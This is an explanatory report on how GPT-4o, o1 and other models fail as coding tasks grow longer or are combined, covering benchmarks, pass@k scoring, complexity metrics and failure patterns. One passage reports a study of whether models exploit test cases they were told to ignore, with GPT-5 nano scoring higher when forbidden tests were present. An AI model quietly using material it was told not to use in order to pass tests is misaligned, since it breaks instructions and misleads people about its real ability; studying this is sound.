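# Where GPT-4o and o1 begin to fail as coding tasks grow more complex, and how users find that point

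## What were GPT-4o and o1, and what makes a coding task complex?

GPT-4o and o1 are large language models that OpenAI released in 2024. They generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both could write a short program from a plain English description, but they failed more often as the requested program grew. People who relied on them wanted to know where this decline began. The answer depends on how task size is measured and how often the model needs to succeed.

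### The two models

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model accepts text, audio, images and video, and the launch focused on those abilities. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the model matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on code while running twice as fast at half the price.

OpenAI then kept changing the model under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT list several updates to GPT-4o from August 2024 onwards, including one in April 2025 that the company reversed four days later. An update in January 2025 moved the cutoff of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and OpenAI advertised another, in March, as better at code. Programmers using OpenAI's API could choose among dated versions from May, August and November 2024. A score for "GPT-4o" therefore applies to only one version, and two studies of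 GPT-4o may have tested different versions.

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. OpenAI (2024) described o1-mini as a faster version that was particularly effective at coding. All three are reasoning models, meaning that OpenAI trained them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was not working.

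Unlike GPT-4o, o1 can abandon a bad first idea before it replies. Every token GPT-4o generates goes straight into the reply and builds on the ones before it, so a wrong opening line tends to stay and affect the rest. A user can ask GPT-4o to write out its steps in the reply first, and the developer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of that technique. o1 does its trial and error in a separate stretch of text before the reply, where it can drop one approach and start another. In OpenAI's own launch tests, o1 did much better than GPT-4o in simulated programming contests, which are a narrow kind of coding.

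Users never see o1's raw chain of thought. ChatGPT shows a model-written summary of it, and at launch the API returned none of it, though OpenAI billed for the hidden tokens as output. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep an unedited chain of thought that it could monitor. As a result, someone checking a wrong program from o1 can't read the full reasoning that produced it.

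The hidden reasoning tokens also counted toward o1's output limit. In September 2024 GPT-4o could produce at most 16,384 tokens in one reply and o1-preview 32,768, but OpenAI advised setting aside about 25,000 for reasoning, as Willison noted. Following that advice left o1-preview roughly 7,800 tokens for the program itself, under half of GPT-4o's allowance. Willison later gave the full o1's limit as 100,000. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers its 2026 models, still describes reasoning tokens as invisible through the API, though they take up space and cost money.

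Newer models have since replaced both. In ChatGPT, o3 and o4-mini replaced o1 for most paying users in April 2025, according to BGR's *OpenAI Debuts o3 And O4-Mini Advanced Reasoning Models*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day, by OpenAI's count (OpenAI, 2026). Businesses and universities could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The models stayed available through the API for longer. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 as the last day for the remaining versions of GPT-4o, so anyone who wants to rerun an old GPT-4o test has a few weeks left.

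| Model | Release | API shutdown | Replacement OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 versions | 2024 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 28 July 2025 | o3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 27 October 2025 | o4-mini |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

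The newest general OpenAI models in endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a table of release and retirement dates, are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November 2026. Astra is among the strongest public models from any company.

### Grading code with tests

Researchers mostly grade generated code by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Comparing a generated program's text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs can do the same job. They instead used unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output against the correct one. An attempt counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems with an average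 of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's single first attempt passes all the tests. It is one case of pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

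1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the 200, are all failures. When k = 1, the expression equals c / n, the proportion of attempts that passed.

An average of this kind hides a lot of variation. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and a single attempt by Codex passed with probability 0.9. The probability was 0.17 for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code. A benchmark made of only these problems would have a pass@1 of about 36%, though none of the three has a pass rate close to that. Retrying also helps less than you would expect from the average. If each problem had a 36% chance, three attempts at each would solve about 74% of them. With the actual probabilities,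 the expected share is 48%, and most of the gain comes from the problem about summing odd numbers.

Tests can also misjudge whether a program is correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and the pass@1 of the models it evaluated fell by up to 19.3% because some programs that had counted as correct gave wrong answers on inputs the original tests didn't cover. Chen and colleagues point out that a model given a vague task description can also write a valid program that the tests reject.

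### Five measures of complexity

Take a small function that prices a parcel:

```python
def parcel_price(weight, express):
    if weight <= 0:
        return None
    price = 5
    if weight > 10:
        price = 9
    if express:
        price = price * 2
    return price
```

It is nine lines of code long. Lines are easy to count, and the count tracks effort fairly well for programs written in the same style, but a list of two hundred country names, one per line, takes almost no thought to write.

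Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and it equals the number of decision points plus one. The parcel function has three decisions, each an "if", so its cyclomatic complexity is 4. The same number can be calculated by drawing the function as a graph, with a node for each block of commands, a node for the exit, and an arrow wherever one block can follow another. The graph has 8 nodes and 10 arrows, and arrows minus nodes plus 2 is 4. A parcel can take five complete routes through the function, one for rejection because of an impossible weight and four for the combinations of light or heavy with standard or express. Only four of the five are independent, because the heavy express route recombines steps from the others. McCabe also proposed testing each independent path, which takes at least four tests for this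 function. If no test used a heavy parcel, a program with the wrong heavy price would pass.

The number of requirements is the number of separate things the code must do according to the task description. The parcel function has four: it must reject weights of zero or less, charge 5, charge 9 above a weight of 10, and double the price for express. This measure is imprecise because another reader might split the same sentence differently and get three or five, but a user can count requirements before any code exists.

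The number of files touched is a measure of complexity for changes to an existing program. Renaming one function may mean editing every file that uses it, and a model that misses one of those files breaks the program even if each edit is trivial. The number reflects how much of the program has to stay consistent, but it is a poor measure of how hard any single edit is.

Human time to complete is how long a skilled person needs for the task, including reading, searching and debugging. It reflects difficulties that the other counts miss, and researchers have fitted curves relating it to model success. It also depends on the person, since the author of a program may need ten minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer a day.

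The same task can be simple by some of these measures and complex by others. Suppose an online shop records some orders under the wrong date because one part of the program uses the server's local time and the rest uses universal time. The fix changes one line in one file, adds no branches and has to meet a single requirement, so by four of the measures it is about as small as a task gets. A competent programmer who doesn't know the system could still spend most of a day on it, because nearly all the work is finding that line.

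Nobody knows for certain how many lines, branches and files a solution will have until someone has solved the task. To judge beforehand whether a request is too big, a user can count its requirements and estimate how long it would take a person.

### The failure threshold

A model's failure threshold is the task difficulty at which its success rate drops below a level the user has chosen, such as 80% or 50%. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues took 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex to write functions that chained several of them together. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. The researchers contrasted this with a human programmer, who they thought should be able to handle a chain of any length after handling a chain of two. Codex is five years old and much weaker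 than GPT-4o, so this rate of decline does not carry over to later models. But when the pass rate falls steadily like this, there is no particular length at which the model stops working, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

The invented figures below show how much the choice matters. They give the success rate of an imaginary model on programs of different sizes.

| Lines in the finished program | First attempts that pass all tests |
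|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 25 | 90% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 200 | 47% |
| 400 | 24% |

A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time finds the threshold just past 50 lines. For a user who needs 95%, it is just past 10 lines, and for one who accepts 50%, interpolating between the table's rows puts it near 185. Two users could therefore honestly report that the same model "breaks down" at 50 lines and at nearly 200.

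The success rate a user needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A model that succeeds half the time may be well worth using if good tests catch a wrong program within seconds and the user can ask again. But 95% is probably too low if nobody will check the code before it runs on customers' accounts.

If success collapses over a narrow range of sizes, the 80% and 50% points lie close together and it hardly matters which one is used as the threshold. On a shallow curve like the one above, they lie far apart. Sorting the same results by human time or by files touched would give a different curve, perhaps a steeper one, with thresholds in different units. Stricter tests also shift the threshold. If additional tests took five percentage points off every row of the table, the 80% threshold would move from about 53 lines to about 39, with no change in the model.

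## How often did GPT-4o fail on single functions, and did code complexity explain it?

GPT-4o's failure rate on single Python functions ranged from 4% to 72%, depending on the benchmark. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3.2 on 865 tasks from four benchmarks, giving each model one attempt per task.

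The tasks included 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP, a collection of beginner-level Python exercises. Another 175 came from LiveCodeBench, which gathers problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder. These problems came out between January and April 2025, so the 2024 versions of GPT-4o can't have trained on them. That rules out contamination, where a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. The other 148 tasks came from BigCodeBench-Hard, which relies heavily on calls to outside libraries. Its developer, BigCode, describes this subset of BigCodeBench as more challenging and closer to what users ask for.

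The table sets the failure rates beside the size of each benchmark's reference solutions, the correct programs that come with the tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o failures | GPT-4o failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4 failure rate | Average lines in solution | Average cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 14 of 378 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval | 25 of 164 | 15.2% | 1.2% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
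| LiveCodeBench | 85 of 175 | 48.6% | 30.9% | 29.5 | 9.0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 107 of 148 | 72.3% | 73.6% | 15.9 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o did far worse on the two benchmarks with longer solutions, so length seems to matter. But it failed BigCodeBench-Hard much more often than LiveCodeBench, even though BigCodeBench-Hard's solutions are about half as long and have about half as much branching. It also failed HumanEval four times as often as MBPP, though their solutions are nearly the same length.

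Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, also did worse on harder functions. It failed almost nothing on HumanEval but 31% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Surprisingly, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o on BigCodeBench-Hard. All six models failed 76 of the 107 tasks that GPT-4o failed there, but only one of the 25 it failed on HumanEval. Since other models could solve nearly all of those 25 tasks, the fault probably lies with GPT-4o. The 76 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks that no model solved need a closer look.

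The way researchers present a task also changes the failure rate. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o failed about 30% of a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP tasks, roughly eight times the rate Sharifloo and colleagues found. The two teams nearly agreed on HumanEval, at 11% and 15%. They used different MBPP subsets and may have worded the prompts differently. MBPP descriptions are often a single line, as Sepidband and colleagues point out, so a small addition to the prompt could make a large difference.

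### Whether complexity predicted failure

For every task, Sharifloo and colleagues measured the reference solution's length, cyclomatic complexity, function calls, nesting depth, use of data structures and use of recursion. They then checked whether each metric rose with the number of models that failed the task. They report R² values, which give the share of the variation in failure that a straight-line fit to one metric accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

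On LiveCodeBench, the best single complexity metric had an R² of 0.32 (p < 0.000001), leaving about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Length, cyclomatic complexity and function calls were all among the stronger metrics. On HumanEval and MBPP, the R² values were close to zero. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting depth had R² values of about 0.14 to 0.15, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

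The three weak results are limited evidence against a link between complexity and failure. HumanEval and MBPP solutions average six or seven lines, and all six models solved 69% of the HumanEval tasks and 84% of the MBPP tasks. With so little variation in length or failure, a correlation would be hard to find even if one existed. The BigCodeBench-Hard p-values are also puzzling, because an R² of 0.14 across all 148 tasks would give a p-value far below 0.001. The regression probably used fewer data points, and complexity may matter more there than "not significant" suggests.

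Sepidband and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion about complexity metrics. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether model-generated code would pass, using 53 properties of that code, whereas Sharifloo and colleagues had measured the reference solutions. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92% of the time on HumanEval, 90% on a set of LeetCode problems, 74% on MBPP and 72% on BigCodeBench-Hard.

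The metrics predicted GPT-4o's results at best a few percentage points better than guessing the same outcome every time. GPT-4o passed 89% of the HumanEval tasks, so predicting "pass" every time would be right 89% of the time. It passed 91% or 92% of the LeetCode problems, so the same guess beats the regression there. If GPT-4o failed BigCodeBench-Hard as often here as it did for Sharifloo and colleagues, predicting "fail" every time would also be right 72% of the time.

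Program length is one modest warning sign for users. In the same experiments, GPT-4o's failed programs tended to be longer than its successful ones, whereas GPT-3.5's failures were more often too simple. Telling GPT-4o to retry with different values for the five most predictive metrics raised its HumanEval score from 89% to 95% over five rounds, while plain retries raised it to 91%. On MBPP and LeetCode, the metrics made almost no difference.

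### Four ways the code went wrong

Since complexity explained so little, Sharifloo and colleagues went through the 114 tasks that all six models had failed and compared each program with the tests it failed. They found four recurring patterns. A task can show more than one pattern because the six models wrote different programs. HumanEval and MBPP contributed only three of the 114 tasks, so the table leaves out both benchmarks.

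| Failure pattern | LiveCodeBench (35 tasks) | BigCodeBench-Hard (76 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem mapping | 20 | 24 |
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 31 | 35 |
| Formatting mistakes | 10 | 32 |
| Edge case mishandling | 1 | 27 |

In wrong problem mapping, the code solves a familiar problem that resembles the requested one. HumanEval task 132 gives a string of square brackets and asks whether some selection of them, kept in order, forms a valid sequence with at least one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the textbook problem of checking for balanced brackets. Their programs stored each opening bracket, removed one at each closing bracket, and returned True at the first sign of nesting. Such a program can return True for `[[]` because the closing bracket completes a pair inside another open bracket, but the right answer is False because the outer bracket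 never closes.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake on a HumanEval task that Sepidband and colleagues describe. The prompt asks for the even digits between two numbers, but GPT-4o's function returned all the even numbers. Given 10 and 14, it returns 10, 12 and 14, when the expected answer is an empty list because no single digit lies in that range.

A flawed or incomplete algorithm starts from the right idea but leaves out a step or gets one wrong. One BigCodeBench-Hard task asks for a series of sales figures from a given start date and a regression forecast of future sales. The models' programs processed the data and ran the regression correctly, but they could not handle sales that rise and then fall.

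Edge case mishandling means the code works on ordinary inputs but breaks on unusual ones. In a task to convert files of several types to CSV (a plain-text table format), every program looked only at the top level of the source folder and missed files in subfolders. A formatting mistake is an otherwise correct answer in the wrong form. One LiveCodeBench problem required answers as text in quotation marks, such as `"23"`, but the models' code returned the bare number.

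Models used flawed algorithms in 31 of the 35 LiveCodeBench tasks that none of them solved, and mishandled edge cases in only one. This fits the correlation with complexity on that benchmark, since a longer solution has more steps to get wrong. On BigCodeBench-Hard, formatting and edge-case errors were almost as common as flawed algorithms, and a short function can fail in either of those ways as easily as a long one.

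### Vague prompts and over-strict tests

Many failures on BigCodeBench-Hard were due largely to incomplete prompts. Each task has a Complete version, with a long, structured description of the function, and an Instruct version, with a short request like one a person might type. Sharifloo and colleagues used Instruct and found that its prompts often left out details that the tests checked, so a program passed only if the model guessed those details correctly. Some programs failed because they wrote a CSV file with sensible column names that differed from the ones the tests required.

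This helps explain why Llama 3.3, the weakest of the six models on HumanEval and MBPP, had the fewest failures on BigCodeBench-Hard, with 101 against Claude Sonnet 4's 109. One task was to write code that goes through the addresses on a network. Claude Sonnet 4's code skipped the two addresses that networks reserve for special purposes, as Python programmers normally would. Llama's code followed the literal wording of the prompt by going through every address, and it passed.

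An experiment with a different aim gives a rough idea of how much the missing information matters. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, wanted to know whether models would use test cases after being told to ignore them. They ran five models on the Instruct version of BigCodeBench-Hard, with and without the tests in the prompt. Without the tests, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o, had a pass@1 of 24.4%. With all of them it reached 49.2%, and with about half of them 39.5%. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 23.6% to 54.7%. (GPT-5 nano did slightly better still, at 52.4%, when the prompt included the tests and forbade their use.)

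Missing requirements probably don't explain the whole gain. Tests also serve as examples, which can help even when the task is clear, and a model can write code that works only on the inputs shown. About half of the tasks stayed unsolved with every test visible to the model, so some of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

Some of the tests are wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists several from the full BigCodeBench, including one that contradicts the word "inclusive" in its own prompt and one that relies on a web address that no longer works. The researchers re-reviewed all 1,140 tasks to produce a corrected version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that, on another benchmark made of repairs to real software projects, two models had lost 44 runs because of a fault in the old grading program. On the repaired benchmark, the strongest current models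 solve about 99% of the tasks.

Reasoning models did only a little better than GPT-4o on BigCodeBench-Hard. *BigCodeBench* (Walker, 2024), a company guide that has since been updated, reports that o1 scored 38.5% on Complete and 32.4% on Instruct on the official leaderboard of April 2025. GPT-4o passed 27.7% of the Instruct tasks in tests by Sharifloo and colleagues, though the settings differed. This gap is much smaller than the one OpenAI reported on contest problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the leaderboard with an average of 35.8%, and the project has published no newer official results, according to Walker. Because so many of the tasks are faulty or underspecified, a low score is weak evidence of how large a function a model can write.

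### Longer tasks and older models

Studies from 2024 had already found that accuracy fell as solutions grew longer. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, and on 600 problems from APPS+, a collection of contest-site problems in three levels of difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo did best. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched it on code, so GPT-4 Turbo's results are a reasonable guide to the early GPT-4o.

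| Task set | Tokens in description | Lines in solution | Cyclomatic complexity | API calls | GPT-4 Turbo pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 49 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 79.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 131 | 11.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 85.4% |
| APPS+ introductory | 308 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 72.0% |
| APPS+ interview | 480 | 27.4 | 6.4 | 15.1 | 46.5% |
| APPS+ competition | 555 | 33.7 | 6.9 | 18.4 | 36.0% |

An API call is a call to a ready-made function. If these averages formed a smooth curve, GPT-4 Turbo would reach its 50% failure threshold at a little under 27 lines. But solution size can't be the only cause of failure. HumanEval+ and introductory APPS+ solutions are almost identical in length and branching, yet GPT-4 Turbo scored 13 points lower on the APPS+ problems, and the seven-model average dropped from 64.8% to 44.4%. The APPS+ descriptions are more than twice as long, and Dou and colleagues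 found that they contain a lot of background unrelated to the algorithm. The APPS+ scores may even overstate the models' ability, because so many developers train on APPS. Sharifloo and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason.

Long descriptions hurt the models of 2022 and 2023 much more. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined 557 wrong HumanEval solutions from six of these models. When the prompt was longer than 150 words, 64% of the failures were "garbage code", meaning only comments, meaningless snippets or code that took an entirely wrong approach. When the reference solution had more than 12 lines, the share was 56%. These percentages count only failed solutions, so they don't show that most long prompts produced garbage code.

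The collapse occurred mainly in small models. Four of the six models, none with more than 16 billion parameters, produced 497 of the 557 wrong solutions, while GPT-4 produced 18 and never wrote a meaningless snippet. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed less often than the other models, but their wrong programs typically needed more editing to correct. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) describe a similar result from their earlier test of ChatGPT, whose code was correct less often on more complex tasks.

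### Reading code instead of writing it

Complexity has a clearer effect when a model has to read code. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, gave two models 300 short Python functions, each with a specific call, and asked for the value it would return. Each question has one right answer, so vague prompts can't affect the result. They sorted the functions into bands by cyclomatic complexity (1 to 3 for low, 4 to 6 for medium, 7 or more for high) and moved a function up a band if its nesting was deep enough. The parcel function from the previous section has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, so it would be in the medium band.

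| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% |

On a smaller set of 60 functions, the researchers asked what a function was for, what one of its variables did, or how it handled an unusual input. Accuracy fell less steeply, from 100% to 75% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 90% to 60% for CodeLlama. Their explanation is that a model can often recognise a function's general purpose from its overall shape, but to predict an exact output it must follow every branch and loop, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

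The bands also differ in where their functions came from. All 72 high-complexity functions came from LeetCode or BigCodeBench-Hard and none from HumanEval or MBPP, so unfamiliar material may account for part of the drop. Both models are years behind the current ones, and the prompt told them to return only the final value, so they could not work through the function in writing. Still, *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a related task, in which language models translated Python programs into formal models that a computer can check. Programs with more branches, deeper loops and more variables were less likely to yield a formal model that ran.

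## What happens when several easy tasks are combined into one?

*A Case Study of Web App Coding with OpenAI Reasoning Models* (Cui, 2024) tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on a benchmark called WebApp1K. Both models wrote a small web component correctly about nine times in ten, but they failed between a third and a half of the time when one prompt asked for two such components. The models had already attempted each component separately, so this comparison avoids a weakness of the single-function studies, where long functions differed from short ones in subject and prompt quality as well as length.

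WebApp1K has 1,000 tasks in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. Each task covers one action on a page, such as submitting a form or listing a blog's posts. The model gets two tests instead of a description, one in which the server accepts the request and one in which something goes wrong. It has to write a component, usually 40 to 50 lines long, that passes both. *Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) reports that people chose the 20 kinds of application, from blogging to pet care, and GPT-4o wrote the tests. Because the prompt contains the tests that grade the code, missing requirements can't explain the failures here, though they explained many on BigCodeBench-Hard.

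Cui built the harder version, WebApp1K-Duo, by randomly pairing tasks from the same kind of application. The model had to write one component that passed all four tests. Pairing lengthened the prompt from about 500 tokens to about 1,000.

### What multiplication predicts

A model should succeed less often on a pair of tasks than on either one alone, even if pairing makes neither harder, because it has to get both right. The independence baseline is the success rate expected on the combined task if the model failed each part independently. For o1, which gets each part right 95.2% of the time, the baseline is 0.952 × 0.952, or about 91%. For GPT-4o, it is 0.885 × 0.885, or about 78%. Both models fell about 25 percentage points short of their baselines.

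| Model | One component | Independence baseline for two | Actual score for two | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.2% | 90.6% | 65.2% | 25.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 88.2% | 66.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 85.9% | 68.7% | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 78.3% | 53.1% | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 83.4% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 20.6 |

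With 1,000 tasks in each set, chance alone would move these scores by only a point or two. However, the two GPT-4o scores come from different versions of the model. Cui used the August 2024 version for single components and "chatgpt-4o-latest", OpenAI's name for the version then running in ChatGPT, for the pairs. The 2025 paper attributes the paired score to the August version, so one of the labels may be wrong. The difference probably matters little, because independent failure alone would produce 53.1% only if the version used for the pairs scored just 73% on single components, well below DeepSeek-V2.5.

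Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the baseline. In Cui's 2025 results it reached 75.0% on pairs, less than three points short, possibly because Anthropic had updated the model. Pairing tasks therefore doesn't have to lower the success rate much below what multiplication predicts, and the large shortfalls are partly a weakness of particular models.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the model is as likely to solve each part inside the combined task as on its own, and that solving one part does not change its chance of solving the other (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026). *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers should multiply the rates within each combined task before averaging, because multiplying averages can give a different number. The error from multiplying averages is probably small here. If some kinds of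 application are easier than others, pairing tasks of the same kind makes the correct baseline slightly higher than the table's, and the true shortfall slightly larger.

The same reasoning predicts a failure threshold. If a model solves each part with probability p, it solves n independent parts with probability pⁿ. That falls below a chosen level s when n reaches this value, rounded up:

log(s) / log(p)

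With p = 0.952 and s = 0.8, the result is 4.5, so o1-preview should have dropped below 80% at five components, but it was at 65% with two. GPT-4o should have stayed above 50% until the sixth component, but it had fallen to nearly 50% with two. Anyone who tested these models on single components and multiplied the success rates would have badly overestimated how many components they could combine in one task.

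Peng and colleagues stress that a shortfall alone isn't enough to identify its cause. The parts may be harder to do side by side, or the model's earlier work may interfere with its later work. Telling these explanations apart takes further experiments, such as having the model repeat the later work from a clean starting point.

Combining tasks also makes retries less useful, because one attempt has to get everything right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives the example of two problems that a model solves half the time each. The model solves both 56% of the time if it gets two attempts at each problem separately, but only 44% of the time if it gets two attempts at the combined task. A user can gain by asking for the parts separately and keeping whichever succeed, though spreading a task over several messages causes other failures. Even on single WebApp1K components,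 ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score only from 88.5% to 90.9%.

### Why pairs failed

Cui's original version of the paired tests produced much worse scores. Each test file began with two lines like these:

```javascript
import TaskA from './TaskA_B';
import TaskB from './TaskA_B';
```

A JavaScript file can have only one default export, the item that other files get when they import from the file without curly braces. They can import it under any name. Both lines therefore import the same component under different names, and the only correct answer is a single component that does both jobs. The models usually wrote two separate components, one for each name, or only one of the two. o1-preview and o1-mini passed none of the 1,000 tasks, while GPT-4o passed 2.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32%. The scores in the table come from a second version, in which Cui replaced both names with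 "App".

To see what had gone wrong, Cui pasted a prompt into ChatGPT and read the summary of o1's reasoning, since the API hides the reasoning itself. In the summary, o1 planned two components in its first step and never revisited that decision. Changing a name fixed most of the damage, so the zero is weak evidence about how much work o1 could handle. But it does illustrate one way that combining tasks creates new difficulty, since neither task on its own had a second name to misinterpret.

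In Cui's other example, o1-preview missed a requirement that it had met when the post list was a task by itself. The combined task was a blog page where a visitor can add a comment and see all the posts, and its four tests covered success and failure for each action. o1-preview failed only the test in which the server returns an error while the page is loading posts and the page has to display "Internal Server Error". Its code had nothing to catch the error or show the message, and the summary of its reasoning never mentioned the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the combined task.

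Cui suspects that the requirement was missed because the prompt was longer. That is plausible, but one pair is weak evidence, and o1's results varied from run to run. The o1 models solved another task, which asked for a support form that contacts the server even when its title field is empty, but o1-preview failed it when Cui reran the prompt in ChatGPT.

The failed programs were usually close to correct. Of the 160,000 attempts at single components that Cui collected from 16 models without built-in reasoning, only 172 had syntax errors. About 93% of the error logs contained one error or two of the same type, generally pointing to the same line. On pairs, the models made the same kinds of mistakes more often. A user would typically have received a page that ran and looked finished but didn't do one of the things it was supposed to.

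*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) tested how models lose details in a more controlled way. It joined pairs of school maths questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second, and compared the results with the same independence baseline. Some models got the first question wrong more often just because another followed it, skipping details such as "per month" that they had noticed when the question stood alone. Others solved the first question but then made small mistakes in the second. The shortfall depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on single questions but fell much further below the baseline on pairs.

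Reasoning models also have trouble dividing their effort between tasks. *R-HORIZON* (2025) gave 25 of them up to five LiveCodeBench problems in one prompt and counted an answer as correct only if every program passed. Performance fell even though the problems were unrelated, and it fell more steeply than on maths. Even o4-mini, one of the models that replaced o1 in ChatGPT, did worse. On sets of maths problems, models in the DeepSeek-R1 family spent more of their reasoning on the early problems. As sets grew longer, models also often stopped before answering everything. This would fit o1-preview's omission of the last of four tests, though one example can't confirm it.

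### Reusing a function the model has just written

The two halves of a WebApp1K pair share a page but otherwise do unrelated jobs. Larger programs are usually more connected, with some functions calling others. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this connected case by giving each HumanEval problem a harder companion. The model has to solve the original problem and then use its own solution to solve the new one, all in one reply. For example, if the original problem is to sort a list, the companion might be to sort several lists and merge them.

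DeepSeek-V2.5, a language model, wrote the new problems and draft solutions. The researchers ran them, found that only 64% of the HumanEval drafts worked, and corrected the rest by hand over two more rounds. They did the same for MBPP. They also tested each model with a worked example added to the prompt.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro with one example | MBPP | MBPP Pro | MBPP Pro with one example |
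|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 86.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

GPT-4o solved 148 of the 164 original HumanEval problems but only 123 of the HumanEval Pro versions, while o1-mini fell from 160 to 125. Yu and colleagues' abstract gives o1-mini's original score as 96.2%, instead of the 97.6% that 160 problems represent. The lower figure may be an average over several runs, since no whole number of problems out of 164 produces it. With either starting score, o1-mini began well ahead of GPT-4o and ended barely ahead.

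These drops are weaker evidence of a combination effect than Cui's, because the independence baseline requires a score for each part on its own and the companion problems have none. Yu and colleagues also made the companions harder on purpose. If GPT-4o solved its usual 90.2% of the original functions, it would need to solve only 83% of the companions to reach 75.0%. That rate is plausible for slightly harder functions, since GPT-4o scored 86.0% on the original problems under stricter tests. o1-mini would need to solve only 78% of the companions, but it scored 90.2% on the original problems under those stricter tests, so something beyond ordinary difficulty probably affected it. Contamination may also have inflated the starting scores, because HumanEval had been public since 2021 and the companions were new.

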